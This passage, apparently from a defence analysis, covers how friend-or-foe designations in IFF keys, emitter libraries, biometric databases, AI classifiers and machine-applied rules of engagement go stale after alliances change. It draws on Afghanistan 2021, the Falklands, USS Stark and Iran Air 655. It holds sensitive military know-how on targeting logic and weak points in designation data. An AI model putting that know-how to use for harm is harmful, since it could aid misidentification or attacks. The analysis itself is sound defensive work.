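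Encrypted IFF keys are the easiest of these to keep current because they expire. A unit that misses the new keys stops getting replies from its own side and soon notices. The danger lies in the interval after an alliance breaks, when a former ally's aircraft can still answer as friends until the old keys run out or somebody replaces them early. Most other entries, including those in emitter libraries, have no expiry date. (Some libraries also store a colour code for allegiance next to the signal data.)

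Simulators also store designations, but they are easy to overlook because they are not used in combat. A crew that has shot down the same silhouette in a hundred exercises has learned to treat it as hostile, and updating the battery's library will not undo that habit.

A force can order its own units to load a new file, but it can only ask a partner that holds a copy to do so, and the partner may disagree that the designation has changed. A data-sharing agreement must therefore name a contact on each side and require the recipient of a correction to confirm that it has arrived.

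Each entry in the inventory should list the equipment that stores the designation and the political fact on which the designation depends, such as "the northern neighbour is not an ally". Staff can then find every designation that a coup or treaty has put in doubt, which would be slow if the inventory listed only equipment. Each entry should also list the file the designation came from and the units that receive it, since a correction has to follow the same route as the original.

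An inventory of where designations are stored would help an enemy find the best place to plant a false entry, so it needs protection from unauthorised disclosure and modification. Open Security Architecture's *CM-09 Configuration Management Plan*, a security control for computer systems, requires organisations to define their configuration items and to protect the plan in the same way.

### Afghanistan, August 2021

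The Afghan government fell on 15 August 2021, and within days the forces, aircraft and records of a US partner had changed hands. SIGAR (2026), the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, put American spending on the country's security sector at nearly $90 billion. Defense One (2025) reported that about $7.1 billion in equipment the United States had given to Afghan forces fell to the Taliban, and SIGAR was never able to inspect it.

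Anyone building an inventory that week would have started from bad records, which status accounting can produce for years if nobody audits it. The Pentagon tracked weapons shipments in one database and their arrival in another, incompatible one. Afghan forces tracked their own stocks in a third, but 41 per cent of local arms depots did not use it, and it lost data when a server crashed in early 2021. Personnel records were also unreliable. On 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll system listed 112,924 police officers, with 93.5 per cent present for duty, although the Taliban had taken about half the country's districts by late July.

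Aircraft changed hands fastest. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that satellite images from 16 August appeared to show about 26 helicopters and 21 small aeroplanes at Termez in southern Uzbekistan. *Afghan Military Aircraft Land in Uzbekistan, Move to Tajikistan (Updated)* (2021), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave a similar figure of more than 45 aircraft flown out of Afghanistan.

The entry for the Mi-17 transport helicopter, "Afghan Mi-17: friendly", was correct until mid-August. By the following spring, the Taliban had flown some of the helicopters over a military parade, others had gone to neighbouring countries, and the United States had sent 13 to a base in Arizona. It had also given Ukraine five that were already in Ukraine for maintenance. No single label could replace the old one, because the helicopters now had several users on different sides.

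Uzbekistan's forces had to deal with these aircraft before anyone could have updated a library, and their government gave two accounts of one encounter. Reuters' *Afghan military jet shot down by Uzbek air defences* (2021) relayed a defence ministry statement that air defences had shot down an Afghan jet as it tried to violate the border. Podrobno.uz reported that, according to prosecutors, three Afghan attack aircraft asked permission to land, two Uzbek MiG-29 fighters took off to escort them, and one of the fighters collided with one of the Afghan aircraft. The pilots of both ejected. Because the accounts conflict, the loss is poor evidence of a misidentification. If the prosecutors were right, the controllers sensibly relied on radio contact and escort instead of any stored label for the aircraft type.

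### Records that became dangerous without becoming wrong

Some biometric records needed to be deleted or removed, rather than corrected, after the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems that foreign governments and institutions had built for themselves or helped to build. One of them, run by the Afghan government, held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of soldiers and police to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the ranks. Those entries were still accurate after the takeover, but proof that a man had served the old government could now get him killed.

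A former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days that November and scanned his fingerprints and irises with a captured American device. They told him they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military, but they found no match.

The Intercept had reported the capture of such handheld scanners in August. Most of the data was held on secure remote servers rather than on the devices, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Even so, two US service members told Human Rights Watch that one device could store at least several thousand profiles, including the US agency each person worked for. That is more than enough for a door-to-door search of one district. Unlisted copies can also surface much later. In December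 2022 the New York Times reported that a military database of fingerprints and iris scans was for sale on eBay, in an article listed by Afghan War News.

Daily Sabah reported that the Afghan army and police payroll system had more than 40 data fields for each person. Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban got access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technical staff believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. Another former official told a journalist that the Taliban did have access. Thompson's *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* also cites sources with direct knowledge who said the authorities had got into databases of personal information. If the adviser was right, someone knew where the servers were and acted in time, which an inventory is meant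 to make possible.

Some Afghans had anticipated the danger. A former deputy commander told Human Rights Watch he had registered for his national identity card as a farmer, and five judges had concealed their profession. This may have protected them, but it also means the database was wrong about people who had the most reason to hide. People with technical knowledge were at risk too. The Taliban reportedly detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems to force the company to continue the work, but it refused. An inventory should therefore name the people who can operate each system, and a plan for a collapse should include evacuating them.

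### The inventory that the collapse required

The table lists what US and allied staff would have needed to check, and how far public sources show that anyone did.

| Item | Action needed | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Track each one by its current holder | Partly dealt with: dozens left the country and US forces disabled 78 at Kabul airport, but the Taliban later flew others |
| Vehicles and small arms | Stop treating US-made equipment as a sign of an ally | Most stayed behind; changes to identification rules are not publicly known |
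| IFF codes and radio keys | Cancel any that Afghan units held | Not publicly known |
| Jammers against roadside bombs | Assume that an enemy can study their signal files | The Taliban captured some; changes to similar US equipment are not publicly known |
| Handheld biometric scanners | Wipe or destroy them | Not fully dealt with: the Taliban captured some and reportedly used one |
| US central biometric database | Protect it, then review entries on former allies and on Taliban members | The Pentagon said it had protected sensitive data; any review is not publicly known |
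| Army and police payroll system | Remove the servers or delete the data | Disputed |
| Identity-card, court and intelligence service systems | Remove, lock or delete them | Apparently not dealt with, though Human Rights Watch could not verify Taliban access to every system |
| Maps and target files | Re-mark former partner bases and check protected sites | Not publicly known |
| AI models, training labels and simulators | Find any that treat Afghan army equipment as friendly | Not publicly known |

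Armed forces rarely announce that they have cancelled a set of codes, so the gaps in the public record do not prove neglect. More is known about aircraft and databases because reporters can count aircraft in satellite images, and people who fear a database will talk to human rights researchers. The record does establish that the biometric data needed a removal plan before the crisis, since there was little time to make one in August.

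### Designations that no search can find

AI models make the inventory harder to complete. Suppose a drone's image classifier was trained on footage recorded in Afghanistan up to July 2021, and labellers had marked Humvees with Afghan army crews as friendly. A month later the Taliban were driving the same vehicles.

Staff can use configuration management to record a model's version, its training dates and the drones that carry it. But a learned designation has no entry of its own in the model file, so they cannot search for "Humvee" and find "friendly" beside it. An auditor could confirm that every drone has the approved version and still not know whether that version classifies Humvees as friendly.

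A well-designed search can establish whether a database still contains an old entry, but testing a model can only show that errors are unlikely. If the classifier gets 300 randomly chosen images right, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). The 1 per cent figure also applies only to images like those in the test. The model might still apply the old designation to footage from another season or province.

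The inventory entry for a model therefore has to describe its training and behavior. It should give the sources and latest date of the training data, and say whether "friendly" in the labels meant a type of vehicle or whoever was using it. It should also include test images that would show whether the model still applies the old designation, along with the model's results on them. Changing what the model has learned is a separate task from the inventory, and a harder one.

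The inventory also needs an entry for each model derived from one already listed. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model can keep the old designation under a different name and version number. A search for the original model would miss the new one unless the new model's entry names the original.

Staff can edit a language model's prompts and documents directly, but the designations in them may be implicit. An instruction to "treat reports from partner forces as reliable" doesn't name a country, so a search for "Afghan" would not find it. Before 15 August 2021, the instruction could have covered the Afghan army's reports. After that date, the model might still have treated reports from someone using a captured Afghan army radio as reliable, unless someone who knew what "partner forces" meant had reread the prompt.

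## Recording what a thing is separately from whose side it is on

Finding every copy of a designation helps little if each copy is a single label such as "hostile fighter", which merges equipment type with the user's allegiance. Keeping type and allegiance in separate fields lets a record stay usable after a political change. Each field also needs its own source, date and owner, because the facts come from different people and go out of date at different speeds. An engineer's measurement of a radar's frequency holds until someone modifies the radar, but whether the radar's user is an ally is a government decision that can change overnight.

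Suppose the library of the battery on the northern border lists 40 types of radar and radio that the neighbour uses, all marked hostile, and an enemy to the east uses 15 of the same types. If the neighbour joins the alliance and staff change all 40 labels to "friendly", the battery would also identify the eastern enemy's aircraft as friendly when they carry those types. Staff therefore have to research each entry, and neither "friendly" nor "hostile" is correct for the 15 types that both countries use.

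With separate fields, each entry lists the type's known users, and a second table gives each user's allegiance. Staff change one line in that table, from "northern neighbour: hostile" to "northern neighbour: friendly". The system then shows the 25 types that only the neighbour uses as friendly. It correctly shows the other 15 as either friendly or hostile, so the crew knows to look for other evidence.

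### The US Air Force's four colours

The Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (DAFMAN 10-703, 2021) comes close to this rule. It governs the data that lets US jammers and warning receivers recognise signals, and sorts that data by user into four colours. The manual was still in use in December 2024, when Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024) applied it to the base's fighter wing.

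| Colour | Users | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Hostile users outside the United States | Intelligence production centres |
| BLUE | US armed forces | Operations staff, programme offices and an Air Force intelligence squadron |
| GRAY | Foreign armed forces that are not hostile | Decided case by case |
| WHITE | Users who are neither military nor hostile, including civilian US agencies | Decided case by case; the Air Force may buy data from the manufacturer |

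The colours came from US laws and policies that gave different organisations authority over different data, so they mainly determine who must collect and maintain it. The Department of the Air Force restricts them to "planning, development and resource allocation purposes only". The department does not tell programmers to store type and allegiance in separate fields, but its examples would be hard to record accurately otherwise.

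In one example, the United States sells a BLUE system to a GRAY country, which later turns hostile and uses it. The system is then "both BLUE and RED". The two versions are the same basic system, though their configurations probably differ. If the library allowed only one colour per system, staff would have to delete a true entry to add another. A commercial product can have three colours if US forces, an enemy and ordinary customers all use it.

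In another example, US forces and the non-hostile Country X both use a system called XYZ. One organisation maintains the data on the American version, another maintains the data on Country X's, and they compare the two as far as they can. If Country X turned hostile, its version would need to be relabelled RED, and a production centre would need to take over its data, since production centres handle RED data.

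GRAY is the hardest colour to manage because its users differ so much. Traditional allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia may volunteer data about their own equipment. An intelligence production centre may collect the data for countries whose alliance with the United States is "neutral" or "unknown". The programme office and the manufacturer prepare the data for American equipment sold abroad before the equipment leaves US control, and a production centre may take over the updates afterwards. Entries may well go out of date at this handover, because the buyer can modify the equipment without telling anyone.

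A crew could not safely use GRAY as a friend-or-foe label because it groups a close ally with a country of unknown loyalty. Allegiance needs its own field with finer categories, such as the friend, neutral and unknown identities used on military displays.

### What a separated record contains

The table shows how the battery's library might describe the neighbour's fighter on the day after the treaty. The numbers are invented.

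| Field | Entry | Source | Date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Fighter model, radar model and version | Signal recordings and photographs | Last recording | Reprogramming centre |
| Known users | Northern neighbour, about 60 aircraft; eastern enemy, about 20 | Export records and intelligence reports | Last count | Intelligence staff |
| Allegiance of each user | Northern neighbour: friendly; eastern enemy: hostile | Treaty; government declaration | Day each took effect | Headquarters, on the government's instructions |

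The table leaves out permission to attack, which belongs with the rules of engagement. If the table included it, a clerk correcting a radar's frequency could change that permission by mistake.

The extra columns make errors easier to find. After a coup, staff can list every allegiance entry that predates it. If a source turns out to be unreliable, they can find every entry that relies on it. They can also enter an allegiance change under a treaty in advance and set it to take effect when the treaty does.

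The "user" in a record sometimes has to be smaller than a country. If an army splits and its northern brigades join the rebels, a record that lists only the national army cannot show the change. The record needs to identify users at the level where loyalties can divide, which may be a brigade, an airbase or, as with the Afghan helicopters in 2021, a single aircraft.

### Three wars with the same equipment on both sides

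When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, both navies had British-designed Type 42 destroyers. The Royal Navy painted a large black vertical mark on each side of HMS Sheffield, one of its Type 42s, to distinguish it from the Argentine ships. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* describes the marking and retells a 2006 statement by Nick Batho, the ship's air defence officer. Batho recalled that the crew were forbidden to practise locking their radar onto British Sea Harrier jets, because Argentina had the same destroyers. Presumably a pilot who detected a Type 42's radar could not have told which navy the ship belonged to. The ban further reduced the crew's already limited chances to train against live targets.

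Argentina also knew from operating its own ships of the same type that the destroyers' search radars had weaknesses, according to Air University's *Death of the 42s*. The radars were designed to find high-flying Soviet bombers and were poor at finding small aircraft at low altitude. A list of a system's users therefore also shows who knows how to defeat it.

In the war over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, Iraq flew Mirage F1 fighters bought from France, a member of the coalition against it. Kuwaiti pilots had escaped to Saudi Arabia in Mirage F1s of their own. France kept its Mirage F1s out of the first days of the air war so that its allies would not mistake them for Iraqi ones and shoot them down. The coalition had to fight without the aircraft during those days.

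Iraq also captured American-made Hawk anti-aircraft missiles when it invaded Kuwait. In the Air Force's present terms, the Hawk was then BLUE, GRAY and RED, although nobody had signed an export contract or changed sides. A library that listed American radars as safe would have been wrong about the captured batteries within days.

In Ukraine, a weapon's type is an even poorer guide to its side. Both armies began the full-scale war in 2022 with T-72 tanks, Su-25 attack aircraft and S-300 air-defence missiles inherited from the Soviet Union. Ukrainian troops then captured Russian vehicles and put many into service. Both sides also fly small Mavic drones, which the Chinese company DJI sells to the public, so the same WHITE product became both friendly and hostile. Russian crews painted letters such as Z on their vehicles, and Ukrainian crews used white crosses, but painted markings are easy to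 change or copy.

The right level of detail for a record depends on the war. Argentina had two Type 42 destroyers, so the Royal Navy could keep track of each one. Nobody can do that for thousands of tanks, and in Ukraine a recent position report from a friendly unit is more useful than any list of who owns T-72s.

### Whether HMS Sheffield's equipment listed the Exocet as friendly

A popular story about HMS Sheffield would perfectly illustrate the danger of merging type with allegiance, but it is almost certainly false. On 4 May 1982 an Argentine Super Étendard jet hit the destroyer with an Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile, and killed 20 of the crew. British warships also had Exocets, and according to the story, Sheffield's equipment therefore listed the missile as friendly and gave no alarm. The story was still going round when Coggan, Pegg and Burke (1995) discussed the war in an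 online newsgroup and one of them blamed confusion over a "friendly" missile type.

The British government denied it early on. Hansard's *HC Deb 17 February 1983 vol 37 c238W* (1983), part of the official record of Parliament, contains a defence minister's answer that the ship's computers had worked effectively and that the claims were "without foundation". The denial is weak evidence on its own, because the government was concealing the Board of Inquiry's main conclusions. The Ministry of Defence released only a heavily censored summary in 2006 and withheld the full report until 2017.

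The full report supports the denial. Cobain (2017) described its findings for the Guardian in *Revealed*. The air defence officer had left the operations room. Another officer failed to react when a nearby ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the approaching aircraft, and nobody fired chaff, the clouds of metal strips that can decoy a missile. The Board found both officers negligent. Cobain's long list of failures does not include the Exocet being listed as friendly, although the Board was willing to record far more embarrassing things.

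It also gives a different reason for the missing alarm, which is that the ship was transmitting to another vessel and this blanked out the equipment that could have detected the jets. Hansard's *HC Deb 09 June 1986 vol 99 cc58-9W* (1986) gives a minister's more exact explanation, that the ship's satellite transmitter interfered with its electronic support measures, the receivers that pick up enemy radar. Sheffield's receivers missed signals that Glasgow's had caught.

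Batho's recollections fit this account. He remembered the electronic warfare director reporting signals from an Exocet just after the impact, so somebody aboard could recognise the missile once the interference had stopped. He was writing 24 years later and had his own conduct to defend, but he had no obvious reason to mislead on this point. If anything, the ship had been having the opposite problem. Batho said that there had been many alarms for the Super Étendard's radar in the preceding days, and that each time the signal had come from a friendly Sea Harrier.

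The crew had bad information about what the enemy could do. Batho recalled intelligence reports that Argentina had not yet fitted Exocets to its Super Étendards, so he expected ordinary bombs. The Board found that he thought the ship was out of the jets' range, after reading an assessment that had arrived in "a sizeable and daunting bundle" of paper. Some of the crew did not know that the jets could refuel in the air. Correct allegiance fields would not have fixed any of these errors. A short, dated entry on the Super Étendard's weapons and range might have helped, if it had been accurate.

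### What silence means when the mix of aircraft changes

When a type has users on both sides, a crew needs other evidence, such as a reply to an IFF query. Silence is weak evidence when enemies are rare among the aircraft of that type, but strong evidence when they are common. Suppose a friendly aircraft fails to answer 5 per cent of the time and a hostile one 99 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile:

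chance hostile = (hostile share × 0.99) ÷ (hostile share × 0.99 + friendly share × 0.05)

The table applies this to 1,000 aircraft of one type, first when 2 per cent are hostile and then when 60 per cent are.

| | 2 per cent hostile | 60 per cent hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 20 | 600 |
| Hostile and silent | 19.8 | 594 |
| Friendly aircraft | 980 | 400 |
| Friendly and silent | 49 | 20 |
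| Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile | 19.8 ÷ 68.8 = 29 per cent | 594 ÷ 614 = 97 per cent |

In both columns, a hostile aircraft is 19.8 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one (0.99 ÷ 0.05), and only the starting share differs.

A system that keeps using the 60 per cent figure becomes dangerous when the type's main user changes sides and the true share falls to 2 per cent. It still rates every silent aircraft as 97 per cent likely to be hostile, but 49 of the 69 or so silent aircraft are friendly, and a crew that trusted the rating could attack all 49.

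A system that still assumes a hostile share of 2 per cent makes the opposite error when an ally defects and the true share rises to 60 per cent. It rates each of the 594 silent enemies as only 29 per cent likely to be hostile. If the crew raises an alarm only for ratings above 90 per cent, it will not raise one for any of these enemies.

The share and the 5 per cent figure therefore each need a source, a date and an owner, like any other entry. The share must also describe the airspace the battery is watching, because a type's worldwide numbers are a poor guide to who is flying it over one border that night.

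A second unanswered query adds almost no evidence, because a broken transponder stays broken and a friendly aircraft that failed to answer once will probably fail again. A program that treated the two silences as independent would multiply the odds by 19.8 twice, wrongly raising the first column's 29 per cent to 89 per cent.

People can also keep relying on an outdated estimate. Sea Harriers had set off every alarm for the Argentine radar for several days, so Sheffield's officers had good reason to think the next alarm would be false too. Batho said the false alarms made everyone more sceptical. The officers' estimate was accurate in the days before Argentina's first air-launched Exocet attack but badly wrong on the day it happened.

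### What image and signal classifiers should report

A classifier is a program that assigns an image or signal to a category. If its categories are "friendly tank" and "enemy tank", each label combines what the object is with whose side it is on, and a change of alliance means retraining the classifier. A safer design has the classifier report only what the sensor can observe. For a tank, the output might be "T-72 family, 94 per cent; white cross on turret, 70 per cent; explosive armour fitted". For a radar signal, it might be the model, the operating mode and any sign of an unusual version. The classifier also needs a way to report that an object matches none of the types it knows, so that it does not label a new vehicle as the most similar known type.

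A second program then looks up who uses T-72s in that area, what a white cross currently means and where friendly units have reported themselves. It combines these into an estimate of allegiance, as in the IFF calculation. When a government changes sides, staff update the tables without changing the classifier. The crew can also see why the estimate changed, which they could not do if one model produced the final answer.

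Some forces will already have classifiers that report only the probability that something is hostile. Engineers can sometimes correct that figure if they know what share of the training examples were hostile. Suppose a model gives a score of about 97 per cent, or odds of 29.7 to 1, and 60 per cent of its training examples were hostile, or 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 19.8, the factor due to the evidence. If the true share is now 2 per cent, or 1 to 49, the corrected odds are 19.8 ÷ 49, or about 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 29 per cent.

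The correction works only if the original scores were accurate and each side still looks and behaves as it did in the training data. The second condition may well fail after a defection, because enemy crews now drive vehicles that the model learned to recognise as friendly. A model that outputs "hostile" without a score cannot be corrected this way.

### When type and side cannot be pulled apart

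Sometimes the data can't separate what a thing is from whose it is. Only the United States flies the F-22 fighter, so every genuine picture of one shows an American aircraft, and a classifier that labels an aircraft "F-22" has in effect labeled it "American". Looking up the F-22 in a table of which countries fly each aircraft may then seem pointless, especially when a missile is seconds away.

The lookup takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second and gives the same answer, but it also provides a place to make a correction if the facts change. Iran's F-14s were an ally's aircraft until the 1979 revolution. A system that stored "F-14: friendly" would then have needed a new entry for the aircraft, when changing one line about Iran should have been enough.

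A model can also learn the side without anyone intending it, which is a harder problem. Suppose every T-72 in the training images had one army's camouflage. Even if engineers labelled the images only "T-72", the model could have learned the paint as part of the type and might fail to recognise the same tank in another army's colours. Separate database fields will not fix this. Engineers have to test the model on images of the same type in other armies' use, and where no such images exist, the record should state that nobody has tested it.

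The separation can also discard useful evidence. A model trained on labelled friends and enemies may pick up differences in formation, driving or radar use that no analyst has listed. In a war like Ukraine's, those small differences may be the best evidence available, so preventing the model from estimating the side could get people killed. A reasonable compromise is to let a second model estimate the side, as long as its output is kept separate from the type and is labelled with the dates of its training data. After a coup, staff could switch off the estimate of side and still know that a vehicle was a T-72.

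Better sensors can help to some extent. The Department of the Air Force notes that the American and hostile versions of a sold system will probably differ, and its manual defines specific emitter identification, a way of recognising an individual transmitter by unique or unintended features of its signal. This can link a signal to a single radar, and so to the radar's last recorded owner. But a radar keeps the same signal when its owner changes. A Hawk battery captured in Kuwait would still have matched its Kuwaiti record, and an analyst could have known that the record predated the invasion only if the entry for its owner was dated.

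## Writing and changing rules of engagement that a machine applies

Even when a library gives the right type and allegiance for every aircraft, whether a battery may fire depends on the rules of engagement. Officers write these rules in ordinary language for other people to interpret. Before software can apply them, somebody has to turn each phrase into a condition a computer can check. When the political facts change, somebody also has to work out which conditions no longer hold.

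### From an order to conditions

Some orders are already written almost like code, with an action and the conditions that trigger it. In 1987, US warships in the Persian Gulf had instructions on when to send an approaching aircraft a second, sterner radio warning. The instructions appear in the inquiry into the attack on the frigate USS Stark, released by the U.S. Navy (2018). A ship had to send the warning if the aircraft did not answer and kept closing, if it gave its identity but its intentions were unclear, or if it claimed to be harmless and then manoeuvred "in a threatening manner".

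A program can easily check whether an aircraft has answered and whether it is getting closer, but it cannot check for "a threatening manner" until somebody defines one, for example as a turn that would bring the aircraft within five nautical miles of the ship. The programmer also has to choose which sensor supplies the course, how old a reading may be, and what happens if there is no reading. The order doesn't specify any of this, so an officer should approve each choice. "Fire if the track is not friendly" sounds like "fire if the track is hostile", but it also covers every unknown aircraft.

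Crews of Aegis warships enter conditions of this kind as doctrine statements. A statement pairs features of a track, such as its speed, height, range and IFF reply, with a response, from alerting an operator to firing automatically. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval technical manuals, refers to crews inserting doctrine by hand to select and adjust a combat system's automatic reactions. Crews can change doctrine quickly because nobody has to rewrite the software, but they can use only the conditions that its designers provided. If the software cannot record warnings, for example, it cannot apply an order to fire only at aircraft that have ignored two of them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

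Air defence was automated mainly for speed. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. Patriot crews can choose semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, or automatic mode, in which the system engages targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Switching modes doesn't change the criteria, so an outdated criterion is more dangerous in automatic mode. The operator is also a weak safeguard if the system is usually right and attention drifts. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* draws on his experience leading the US Army's efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant after the 2003 shootdowns.

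### A rule with five conditions

Suppose that before the treaty, the battery on the northern border may fire only if all five of these conditions are true:

- **Identity:** the aircraft belongs to a force on the declared-hostile list, which includes the northern neighbour and the eastern enemy.
- **Place:** it is inside the defended zone.
- **Time:** the order is in force.
- **Conduct:** it has not turned back or surrendered.
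- **Authority:** the officer with authority for this kind of engagement has approved it.

The table shows what staff would have to change if the neighbour became an ally or if a ceasefire with the eastern enemy began.

| Condition | The neighbour becomes an ally | A ceasefire with the eastern enemy begins |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Take the neighbour off the declared-hostile list | Keep the aircraft labelled as the enemy's, but suspend the declaration |
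| Place | Redraw the zone and add corridors for allied flights | Add any buffer zone in the agreement |
| Time | Match the start of the treaty | End the permission at the agreed minute, in a stated time zone |
| Conduct | Stop expecting the neighbour's aircraft to turn back | Allow fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent |
| Authority | Settle who approves fire in shared airspace | Possibly move approval to a higher headquarters |

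Changing only the list would leave several of the old order's hidden assumptions in place. One was that anything coming from the north belonged to the neighbour. After the treaty, allied, civilian and enemy aircraft could all come from that direction.

The order also assumed that the battery would defend only its own side. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, every set of rules of engagement includes a right of self-defence, but that right might not cover defending others. If eastern jets attacked the new ally's airfield just outside the zone, the battery might have no permission to help, even if every label were correct.

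Approval is also difficult because the ally's officers may now share the network. The Cove argues that an Australian commander cannot substitute a coalition partner's targeting standard for their own, because the commander answers to a different authority. The software should therefore not accept an ally's approval as the battery's own unless both governments have agreed to this.

During a ceasefire, suspending the declaration that the enemy is hostile removes the battery's permission to fire on the enemy's aircraft but keeps them identified as the enemy's. Staff may be tempted to relabel the aircraft as neutral instead. This also stops the shooting, but if the ceasefire collapses, nobody can pick out the enemy's aircraft.

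Software may also check the time only at launch, so a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) could take off ten minutes before the ceasefire and attack ten minutes after it begins. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if they can't.

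The word "ceasefire" can cause problems if one ally's software classifies it as peace and another's as a pause in a war. The Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames* contains a machine-readable checklist, which includes the question of whether all parties define peacetime and wartime status the same way.

### USS Stark and the need for conduct to override status

The five-condition rule has a dangerous gap because it forbids the battery from firing at an attacking aircraft that is not on the hostile list. The crew of USS Stark relied on an aircraft's status in much the same way, although they had no such rule.

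On 17 May 1987 the frigate was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes Iraq as "practically an ally", because US forces were there to defend states that supported Iraq's war effort. Iraqi jets had flown 330 anti-ship missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. AWACS operators labelled the jets "strike support general", not "hostile".

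That evening Stark's crew tracked an Iraqi jet as it approached. At 9:02 p.m. the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later an operator asked to send a warning, and the officer running the watch replied, "No, wait". At 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The jet fired one Exocet missile at 9:07 and another at 9:08, around the time the crew sent their first warning. The crew never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors.

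Stark's orders allowed the crew to act, and told captains that the United States did not intend to "absorb a first attack". The written rules let conduct override status, but the crew did not apply them in time. Software with the five-condition rule would have made the same mistake every time, because Iraq was not on the hostile list.

Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had responded differently to an Iraqi jet. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards the ship. The crew had prepared to defend themselves without harming anyone, and a machine could take many of the same steps automatically, whatever the aircraft's status.

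The Iraqi pilot seems to have treated a ship's location as proof of its identity. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Iraq regarded any ship in an exclusion zone declared by Iran as hostile, and that the pilot was sure his target was inside it. US tracking data put Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. According to the Department of Defense's *Attack on the USS Stark 17 May 1987*, Iraq appeared to accept responsibility for an inadvertent attack. The type of jet, which would not have mattered under a rule based on conduct, is also disputed. The Navy identified a Mirage F1, but Cooper argues in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* that it was something else.

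To close the gap, the battery's rule needs a second route to permission:

authority AND ((identity AND place AND time AND not turned back or surrendered) OR (hostile act or hostile intent))

If conduct has three possible values (attacking, leaving or surrendering, and neither) and each of the other four conditions is either true or false, there are 48 combinations. The old rule permits fire in two of them and the new rule in nine. In each of the seven added cases, the aircraft is not on the hostile list, it is outside the zone, or the order is not in force, so the new rule's safety depends on correctly judging that the aircraft is attacking.

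### Iran Air 655 and the danger of a loose conduct test

After the attack on USS Stark, President Reagan warned Iraq and Iran that US forces would fire on their planes at a hint of hostile intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ship Deaths at 28; Iraq, Iran Warned*. Revised rules also clarified commanders' authority to act before being fired on. On 3 July 1988, less than 14 months after the attack, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing about 290 people.

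The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between take-off and impact. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left an airport that the Iranian air force also used. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" under a standing rule whose details remain secret. Another operator then saw a single military IFF reply associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still reading replies from around the airport. The crew sent nine warnings over two distress frequencies and got no answer. In the final minute, they told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

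The ship's own computers had better information, showing a steady climb and only a civilian IFF code. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But he also found that the captain had followed the rules of engagement, and he recommended no change to them.

Even with correct data, the crew might still have fired. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they would probably have acted no differently without the F-14 report, because the captain had to treat a possible hostile in the same way. The aircraft really was flying towards the ship from a partly military airfield and not answering. A machine with perfect sensors would also have fired if its rule had defined hostile intent by that behaviour.

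The table applies three possible signs of hostile intent to both cases.

| Sign | Iraqi jet, 1987 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying towards the ship | Yes | Yes |
| No answer to warnings | The crew sent none before the first missile | Yes, but the pilot was probably not listening |
| Radar locked on to the ship | Yes, five minutes before the first missile | No |

Requiring a radar lock would separate these two cases but fail in others, because Iranian jets also carried television-guided Maverick missiles, which do not need a radar lock. A civilian code is not decisive either, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used one and followed airline routes.

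A test that accepts weaker signs of hostility will flag more attackers but also more airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. If all of them had come within reach of a warship, a test that wrongly marked one in 10,000 as hostile would have made that mistake about once every six weeks.

Clearer warnings could make an aircraft's failure to reply more informative. Fogarty found that the existing warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and proposed including the aircraft's civilian IFF code. The head of US Central Command rejected Fogarty's wording because he considered a revised local version adequate.

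### Designs and tests since the ethical governor

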